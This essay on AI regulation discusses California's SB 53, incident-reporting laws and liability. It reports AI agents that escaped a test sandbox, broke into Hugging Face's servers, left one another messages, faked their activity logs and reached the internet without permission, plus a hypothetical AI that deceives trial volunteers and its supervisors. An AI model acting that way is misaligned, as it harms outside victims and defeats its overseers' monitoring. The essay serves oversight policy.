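A company that writes its own standard can write an easy one. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A developer has to say how it decides that a model is dangerous, but it could set the threshold so high that no model would reach it for years. It could also promise to "consider appropriate safeguards", a commitment that would be almost impossible to break.

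The law gives companies a reason to be vague. A developer that promises a particular safeguard at a particular level of danger can be sued for breaking that promise, and a competitor that promises nothing definite avoids that risk. Companies can also weaken a promise before it becomes inconvenient. SB 53 permits changes like Anthropic's removal of the cyberattack category from its framework in February 2026, as long as the company publishes the new version and its reasons.

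The penalties are small for companies of this size. California legislators cut the maximum from $10 million per violation to $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. Under the EU's AI Act, fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's penalty clause also covers only large developers, so a smaller developer would not face this fine for failing to publish its basic report.

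A company still has reasons to set a demanding standard, because its customers, employees and investors can compare its framework with those of competitors. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 52%, so most could improve a great deal by copying each other.

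*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their models, using 100 indicators that cover topics from the sources of training data to the effects of models after release. The average score was about 40 out of 100, compared with 58 the previous year, but the two averages are not strictly comparable because the researchers had changed the indicators and added companies. Scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM.

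Both studies came out shortly before SB 53 took effect, so they describe what companies disclosed when disclosure was mostly voluntary. Repeating either study would be a good test of the law. The Transparency Index would probably show the effect sooner, because SB 53 can require a company to add a missing section but not to make it strict. An official can use such scores without being able to produce them, but a framework that scored 8% would still be legal in California if it addressed all ten topics and the company followed it.

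### The first test: GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was in effect treating the model as capable enough to help cause significant harm through cyberattacks.

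Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their capabilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released such a model without these safeguards. If so, OpenAI violated SB 53, the California law that requires companies to follow their own frameworks.

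OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

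Critics rejected both parts of the reply. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, did not find the documents ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any doubtful wording before the release. It also questioned whether OpenAI could show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led international rankings for completing tasks independently. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It had relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its internal experts.

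How much expertise a court would need depends on which reading of one disputed phrase in OpenAI's own document is right. On the Midas Project's reading, the model reached the "high" category, so the court would only have to decide whether OpenAI had applied the safeguards. A lawyer could settle most of that from company records. On OpenAI's reading, the court would also have to decide whether the model could work independently for long periods, and OpenAI itself had no settled test for that.

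SB 53 excuses a company's false statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. This exception does not cover the separate duty to follow the framework, so honest confusion about its wording would not automatically excuse OpenAI. But a court would still have to decide what the framework required, and the ambiguity would help OpenAI.

The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. That is normal for a prosecutor, but it meant the public could not tell whether anyone in government was examining the complaint. A private group had made the allegation after reading public documents, which is how the law is supposed to work, but only the attorney general can bring a case for a penalty.

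Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because, by Johnston's account, the law only requires a company to choose a safety plan, be honest about it and change it openly when necessary. The dispute suggests that even meeting these requirements takes more careful drafting than a voluntary policy usually receives. A legislature could help by requiring companies to state, for each safeguard, exactly what triggers it and how they will measure the trigger. Officials could check whether those statements were present without knowing whether the triggers were sensible.

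### What experts found in Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a good test of how much expertise a reader needs, because it goes far beyond the summaries that SB 53 requires. The 186-page report covers February to July 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for readers interested in cybersecurity, picks out the main changes since the previous edition. Anthropic had raised its rating for the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It had also discovered that one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had had an unnoticed gap for 11 months.

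That gap shows a limit of the ban on false statements. A company can describe its safeguards honestly and still be wrong about them. The good-faith exception would probably protect the company, as it should, but the government would have relied on a mistaken account for most of a year.

Anthropic disclosed some embarrassing problems that it could have kept private. Mowshowitz lists several in *Anthropic Risk Report*, including agents with access to sensitive resources that ran without monitoring or restrictions, and a production training run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. A company that publishes only the legal minimum avoids criticism for problems like these. Officials who judged developers by the number of problems in their reports would therefore penalize the more candid ones.

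The misalignment section alone is more than 60 pages long. Its argument rests on eight claims, some with sub-claims. For example, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and very unlikely to be severely misaligned in ways its tests have missed. Another part covers "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model does slightly worse work than it could across many tasks. To judge such claims, a reader has to know how researchers train and test models, and whether a model might behave better when it recognizes a test.

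METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low in July. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

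Anthropic and METR agreed that the risk was low, but for different reasons, which an official who compared only their conclusions would have missed. The difference matters more for policy than the agreement. The risk may stay low as models improve if good safeguards are keeping it low, but if the cause is the models' limited ability, each more capable model weakens the case, and a government should expect the conclusion to stop being true.

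Jurkovic and colleagues worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was still fairly light, and they had no other inside information. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither.

In November, METR published a deeper study of another risk, that AI would speed up the development of more powerful AI. This time it had the private report and extensive company data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

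*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. Publicly, the company reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. Privately, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that a speed-up of more than 2 was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

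The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so it would be hard to prove false. But it left out how close the estimate was to 2 and how uncertain the company was. An official with only the public report would have had no reason to ask about either.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. Evidence of how a company speeds up its research is useful both to a regulator worried about the speed and to a competitor that wants to match it. METR listed which kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least knew what was missing. It added that much of the redacted evidence was open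 to several interpretations, even for specialists who had seen it.

Expert review can also improve a company's disclosures. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined the same section of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then updated its review to account for planned changes, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly. No law required this exchange, which happened because Anthropic had agreed to let METR review the report.

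More access would not remove all the difficulties. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people are discussing audits of AI companies before the science can support them. Companies don't make standardized safety claims that outsiders could prove or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on an alignment test because it learned to pass that test during training. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish more of the underlying evidence, so that other researchers can develop standards instead of relying on private judgement.

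California's redaction rule lets developers withhold much of that evidence. They may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The full text could help an attorney general who already suspects a violation, but an official who has seen only the redacted version may have no grounds for suspicion.

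## Which dangerous events do incident-reporting laws catch?

A developer's transparency report covers only the risks the developer thought to look for, but incidents also reveal risks nobody predicted. Incident reporting suits a government short of expertise because officials don't have to foresee how a model might fail. If they hear about a failure soon afterwards, they can call in specialists, warn other possible victims and decide whether the rules should change.

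Few companies reported incidents voluntarily. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, CalMatters reported that only three of the 13 companies in a recent study by Bommasani's group regularly did so. The law now requires frontier developers to report what it calls critical safety incidents, and New York and Illinois will require the same from January 2027. How much the states learn depends mostly on what counts as a critical safety incident.

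### The legal definition

The three states use the same definition, which covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

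The threshold for a catastrophic risk is again more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. This definition leaves out some alarming events. For example, if a foreign spy agency copied the weights of the world's most capable model, these laws would not require the developer to report the theft until somebody was hurt. Legislators added the condition of death or bodily injury to SB 53 in late amendments, according to the explainer *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

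California gives developers 15 days to report an incident. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill behind the final RAISE Act, allows 72 hours, as does the Illinois law. In all three states, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police.

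| Rule | When the clock starts | Time to report | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | The developer concludes that an incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours | The AI office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | The developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
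| EU Code of Practice | The developer learns that its model was involved | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

When a reporting deadline starts running can matter more than how many days it allows. A company in California might argue that it has not "discovered" a critical safety incident until its lawyers decide that the event qualifies. This argument is harder to make in the other two states, where the deadline starts running once the company has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred.

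The report can be very short. The text of SB 53 at AGORA lists four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to.

Members of the public can also report incidents through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The reports are exempt from the three states' public records laws. California officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The public gets only an anonymized yearly summary that doesn't identify the models involved, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

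### The European duty

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A single death qualifies without evidence that the model deceived its developer.

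CSIS notes that the Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines by severity. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The first report can be brief, but the developer must update it at least every four weeks and send a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. By then the developer should have explained the chain of events and the root cause, and described any related near misses it knows of.

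This gives the AI Office far more information than California's four items do, though its staff also have far more to read. But the European duty also depends mainly on harm, so a model that escapes its test environment without doing damage would probably not count as a reportable incident.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block such activity and was running the models in an environment that it believed had no internet access. The models got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and, without instructions from any human, broke into its systems to find them.

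The agents carried out about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to a Politico report quoted in the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, also took part.

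Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI traced a security alert to its own agents on 19 July and linked them to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day. OpenAI (2026) published a first account on 21 July. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had also been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

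OpenAI therefore went public one day after making the connection, sooner than any of the three state laws would require, but the details took longer. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details by 24 July, and that a few days later Hugging Face published a 23-page report while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, the same day as an independent investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research.

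Among the August disclosures, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed in late May that agents were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not realize what those observations meant, and the tests resumed. More than seven weeks passed between the first observations and the alert on 19 July. A 72-hour reporting deadline can't shorten such a delay if it starts only when the company understands what it has seen.

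### Was it a critical safety incident?

Of the three state laws, only California's was in force at the time. Soon after the break-in became public, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examined the definition and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the break-in.

They could quickly dismiss the first three categories, which all require actual harm, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. That left the fourth category, which applies only if all three of its parts are met.

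The first part is deception. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks like deceiving the developer. Arnold and Llerena also saw a more innocent reading, that the agents simply used every available means to solve the task. In July, the public could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

METR's investigation, published in late August, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, Mission Local reports. This makes deception much easier to argue. But if California's 15-day reporting period had started on 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, it would have ended on 4 August, three weeks before METR published. OpenAI had the logs and may have known about the faking earlier, but it was still working through a huge number of agent actions with outside help.

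The second part excludes certain evaluations. KQED reads SB 53 as excluding the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them. It covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill on set tasks and did not intend the agents to attack a real company. OpenAI's later timeline strengthens the case that the exclusion does not apply, because the unauthorized messages and internet access began during training runs in May, before the July evaluations.

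The third part, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena note that the break-in caused little financial loss and no injuries, far short of the mass harm in the statute. They accept that greater hacking ability makes a catastrophe more possible, but most improvements in AI do that. However, OpenAI itself called the event a "warning shot" and said that current models could cause loss-of-control incidents. A prosecutor could quote those words, but would still have to say what the risk had increased from and how large an increase is "material", neither of which the law specifies.

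The evidence from August makes the first two parts look fairly strong, and the case depends on the third, which officials without technical training are least able to judge.

### What California's officials concluded

On 10 August, two committees of the California Assembly questioned Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, about the break-in. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Snow said OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The state knew about this and similar incidents through "voluntary public disclosure".

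Snow did not say which part of the definition the event failed to meet. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, told Snow that the test involved a company's size, 50 deaths or injuries and $1 billion in damage. The Assembly's background paper for the hearing defined reportable incidents as those causing death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Both omitted deception, the only category that might have applied. The office may have considered deception, but nothing Snow told the committees showed that it had.

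The state had already reached a conclusion about the event, but OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, would not classify it until the company, which held most of the evidence, had finished investigating. Lindsay said that "loss of control" has both technical and legal meanings.

A spokesperson for the emergency office later defended the law's narrow scope, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That aim is sensible, because Snow's division also helps protect the state's computer networks and is trying to reach more than 1,300 water districts, so it has little use for a report each time a criminal steals an AI company employee's password. But that is not a reason to exclude an attack that no human directed, which Snow had described to the committees as different from the threats the office usually briefs them on.

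Bauer-Kahan thought the law left "gaping holes", and said the state had probably learned more from the companies' voluntary statements than it would have under SB 53. That is hard to dispute, given how little a report must contain. Snow said the office was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with legislators if they needed to change. Legislators have since proposed amendments. The attorney general also announced an investigation, and a lawsuit against OpenAI followed in November.

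### Would the vetoed bill have covered it?

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047. In July 2026, he told KQED that SB 53 was "meaningful and impactful". He later told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill".

The final text of SB 1047 gives this claim some support. It required developers to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of it or of having enough facts to reasonably believe one had occurred. Qualifying events included a model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The break-in fits both descriptions, and neither depends on whether the agents were deceptive or what the test was for.

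But SB 1047 also required the event to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. This condition is similar to the most troublesome part of SB 53's definition. OpenAI could have made much the same argument under the older bill, that a break-in with no injuries and little financial loss did not demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm. Wiener's claim is plausible, but the bill's wording does not make it certain.

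The bill might have made more difference before the break-in than after it. It would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. According to LegiPlex's summary, it would also have created a Board of Frontier Models and required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year from 2027. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the state could by now have been setting up mandatory audits and requiring measures to prevent loss of control. It is impossible to know whether an auditor would have noticed the messages in May.

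### Events that governments heard about late

Hugging Face had its own security team, which detected the attack and announced it. Other incidents became public more slowly.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

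California's SB 53 would probably not have helped, because an intrusion with minor effects is unlikely to involve an injury or demonstrate a greater risk of catastrophe. Even if OpenAI had reported it, the report would have gone to an office in California, and the law does not mention foreign governments among those that may receive a copy. Arnold and Llerena recommend that allies share information about such incidents, and note that the EU's AI Act already allows this where the countries have agreed to protect confidential material.

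European politicians had a similar complaint about the Hugging Face break-in. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, objected that the EU had learned of it from "a company blog post", according to a Chinese news report on the Act's enforcement (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year by then, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026.

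It is also unclear whether the European reporting duty covered the event. The event fits the Code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches well, but the Act regulates models that companies place on the European market, and OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that did most of the damage. The argument that the duty applied is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents copied some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset.

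Anthropic's incidents show how a definition based on deception can miss an event. After reading about the break-in, the company searched about 141,000 of its test records and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organizations. An outside contractor had left the tests connected to the internet, so the models had not needed to escape. Anthropic said the models believed they were still in an exercise, which would make it hard to argue that they had deceived their developer. Anthropic's witness at the August hearing, Kyla Guru, said one of the models was not a frontier model. SB 53 encourages companies to report incidents involving such models but does not require it.

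Guru said Anthropic could check its records because OpenAI had published what happened. If OpenAI had instead sent a confidential report to the state, Anthropic might never have looked. California's yearly anonymized summary would have arrived months later, probably without the details another company would need to search for the same problem.

### Choosing a better trigger

A developer must decide whether its model was deceptive and what the event implies about the chance of a catastrophe before it can tell whether the fourth category applies. Officials would want a report to help them answer those same questions. Arnold and Llerena call this a chicken-and-egg problem, since the law expects a company to already have the information that reporting is meant to produce.

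The problem also makes incident reporting less useful for governments with little technical expertise. To show that a company should have reported an event, the state would have to settle the same technical questions with less evidence than the company has. A company that would rather not report can find a plausible legal reason in any of the three parts.

Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on how much the government or the public could learn from an event. They suggest covering events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that show a failure of safety or security. Deception and loss of control would still be enough to require a report, but events without them could qualify too. They think a wide trigger is fair as long as the reports remain short, and would keep narrow triggers for more demanding disclosures.

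Deciding what counts as "unexpected" still takes judgement. A legislature could instead require a report whenever a developer's model enters another organization's computer system without permission, which is easier to observe. If that rule applied to every model, it would have covered the Hugging Face and Medicare portal cases and all three of Anthropic's, and nobody would have had to work out what the agents were trying to do. It would not have covered the warning signs inside OpenAI in May, when agents were reaching the internet against the company's rules. To learn about those, a government would have to require reports of near misses, in which a safeguard fails but nobody outside the company is harmed.

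| Trigger | What the developer must know first | The Hugging Face case | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury or catastrophic damage | That the harm occurred | Not covered | The report comes after the harm |
| Deception that shows increased risk | Why the model acted as it did, and what this implies | Disputed | The company and the state can argue for months |
| Unauthorized entry into an outside system | That the entry occurred | Covered once OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | Includes some trivial cases and misses earlier warnings |
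| Failure of a safeguard | That the safeguard failed | Covered from late May, if staff had recognized the failure | Produces many reports, which someone has to sort |
| Regular summary of incidents | What happened during the period | Covered in the next summary | Too slow to warn a victim |

Near-miss reporting could produce an enormous number of reports. Arnold and Llerena note METR's finding that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, and most of those attempts harm nobody. Lindsay told the committees that OpenAI and its advisers were examining billions of agent actions from the period around the break-in. If every broken rule required a report, the few that mattered would be hard to find, and only people who understood the systems could identify them. A wider trigger thus shifts some of the need for expertise from the company, which decides what to report, to the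 agency, which has to interpret the reports.

Regular summaries can reduce the load. A developer might report every three months how often its models had tried to escape a test or evade monitoring, and describe the most serious cases. Arnold and Llerena argue that most events don't need an immediate response, and that a fixed schedule lets a company concentrate on fixing the problem first. However, a scheduled report can arrive too late to help with a fast-moving incident. The main intrusion at Hugging Face took only a few days. For urgent cases, Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice straight away, then a full report once the company has dealt with the incident or when officials ask for one.

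California already requires large developers to submit one regular document, a summary of risks from internal use. But developers only have to summarize the assessments they have carried out, and the law sets no minimum standard for those, so a company that assesses less has less to report. California's limits on who may read the summaries also make it hard for officials to pass on what they learn, whereas New York's law will let its office share such summaries with other parts of government.

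A reporting duty can also discourage a company from looking for problems. Anthropic chose to search its records, and the search led to unwelcome publicity. If each discovery also brought a legal deadline and a possible investigation, another company might decide not to search. Arnold and Llerena would let companies submit anonymous, combined reports so that they don't suffer for finding problems, but officials could not then ask a particular company what had gone wrong.

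Laws could instead set a minimum level of monitoring for internal tests as well as released products. OpenAI already had software that reads its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on the July tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

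## Can liability make developers careful without expert regulators?

A regulator that ordered developers to run monitoring software like OpenAI's during internal tests would need to know which tests required it and how good it had to be. Liability leaves those decisions to the company, and a court makes the company pay if its choices harm someone. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to work out how to prevent them.

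Tort law is meant to make companies careful by letting people they injure claim compensation. Its two basic rules are negligence, under which a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, and strict liability, under which it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

### When liability works better than regulation

The economist Steven Shavell, in his classic comparison *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), named four things that determine whether liability or regulation is better: whether the government or the company knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

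For AI, the first of these favours liability, because developers know far more than officials do. A later survey, Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, shows why this matters. Let x be what a company spends on precautions, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and h the harm an accident would do. Society wants the total of precautions and expected harm to be as small as possible:

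total cost = x + p(x) × h

Under strict liability, a company pays for both its precautions and the harm it causes, so the cheapest choice for the company is also the best one for society. To get the same result, a regulator would have to know what each precaution costs and how well it works, while a court has to know only how much harm the company caused.

Liability also costs less to run than regulation, at least when accidents are rare, because regulators have to check every company all the time, while courts get involved only after someone is harmed. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, makes the same point about negligence, although under that rule a court must also judge how careful the company was.

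Developers may escape lawsuits, which weakens the case for relying on liability. Shavell's example is a carcinogen that people can't see or smell, so they never learn that it harmed them. Victims of AI may know they were harmed but not whose model was involved. Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI traced them, and a criminal who runs a downloaded model on a private computer leaves the developer no record to trace. Suing over a chatbot conversation is much easier because the user can usually save it.

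The biggest problem is that the worst accidents could cost more than any developer can pay. Shavell concluded that liability works for ordinary accidents, but that serious hazards to health or the environment also need direct regulation. Frontier AI can cause harms that courts typically handle, such as a chatbot giving one person dangerous medical advice, and harms that they don't, such as a model helping someone start a pandemic.

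*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) found that it is generally best for governments to use both liability and regulation, since regulators lack information and companies may escape paying for the harm they cause.

### When the harm is larger than the company

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages a court might award. Suppose a developer could spend $100 million a year on a precaution that cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%. The precaution would reduce the expected harm to society from $1 billion to $500 million a year, a benefit of five times its cost.

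A developer with $50 billion in assets, however, can lose no more than that. Under strict liability, the precaution would reduce its expected loss from $50 million to $25 million, so a company interested only in money would not spend $100 million on it. The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $200 billion in assets.

A negligence rule improves the incentive somewhat. If the court regards the precaution as reasonable care, a company that takes it owes nothing even if a disaster happens. The precaution then saves the company its entire expected loss instead of half, so it is worth buying for any company with more than $100 billion.

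| Company's assets | Saved each year under strict liability | Saved each year under negligence | Does it buy the $100 million precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $25 million | $50 million | No |
| $150 billion | $75 million | $150 million | Only under negligence |
| $250 billion | $125 million | $250 million | Yes, under either rule |

The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability for AI, partly because bankruptcy limits how much a developer can lose. In his 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, he imagines a developer choosing between two ways to release a model. Each has a 1% chance of disaster, but one disaster would cost $1 trillion and the other $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either would bankrupt the company, so it has no reason to prefer the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release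 might persuade a jury that the company had been careful.

But negligence can also fail when a company is small compared with the harm it could cause. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with $5 billion could cause $200 billion in damage. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1% chance of disaster. An advanced one costs $50 million and leaves a 0.5% chance, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves a 0.1% chance. Ramakrishnan, however, thinks negligence would give the company a significant incentive to choose either of the better programmes.

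The numbers support this for the advanced programme but not for the comprehensive one. If the company keeps the basic programme and a court is certain to find it negligent, its expected cost is $60 million: $10 million for the programme plus 1% of $5 billion. It would rather spend $50 million on the advanced programme if that would satisfy the court. If the court insisted on the comprehensive programme, the company would do better financially to keep the basic one and risk liability, so a stricter standard can lead to weaker precautions.

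These calculations leave out a company's reputation and its managers' consciences, both of which may make it more careful. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that damage to a company's reputation can deter it more than the money it loses in court. But a company that already expects to go bankrupt may become more reckless, which Ramakrishnan calls "gambling for resurrection". A developer facing a ruinous lawsuit, for example, might rush out a more powerful model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

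One remedy in Shavell's survey is for courts to hold a parent company responsible for its subsidiary, which puts more assets at risk. Another is for the government to tax the expected harm in advance. In the $1 trillion example, the tax would be $1 billion a year without the precaution and $500 million with it, so even the $50 billion company would buy the precaution. But officials would have to know both probabilities, which is the kind of knowledge they lack.

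### Weil's plan to charge for near-catastrophes

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a different remedy. No court can collect full damages after a catastrophe, so he would have courts collect them after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. The AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) describes this as letting people sue over "nearly catastrophic" disasters.

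*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of a company that uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug harms 100 people, who each suffer $100,000 in damage, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million.

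The accident also shows that the company released a system that would deceive people and might have done so later, when it could cause far more harm. Suppose the jury decides that releasing it carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm was $2 billion, so Weil would add $2 billion in punitive damages, or $20 million for each victim. A company that foresaw such awards would have to weigh the risk of catastrophe before releasing the system.

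American courts would find this hard to do under present law. They normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to let those damages greatly exceed the compensation. In this case, the punitive damages would be 200 times the compensation. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules.

Estimating the risk is harder. If the jury put the chance of catastrophe at 2% instead of 0.2%, the award would rise to $20 billion. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on some such estimate, and that a jury is better placed than a regulator to make it because the jury has seen how the system failed. That is true, but a jury needs a more exact estimate than a regulator does. A regulator who thinks the $100 million precaution would prevent $500 million in expected harm would be right to require it even if the true figure were only a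 quarter of that. A jury that overestimated the expected harm fourfold would set damages at four times the correct amount.

The jury also has to adjust the award for the chance that the company would never have had to pay it. The $2 billion covers the full expected harm only if a near-catastrophe was certain to happen and end in court. If the chance of that was one in ten, the company would have expected to pay only $200 million when it decided to release the system. The jury would have to award $20 billion to give the company the right incentive, and to calculate that figure it would have to estimate how often dangerous systems fail in small ways first. Weil concedes that the plan works badly if these smaller failures are unlikely, but sees no strong reason to think they are.

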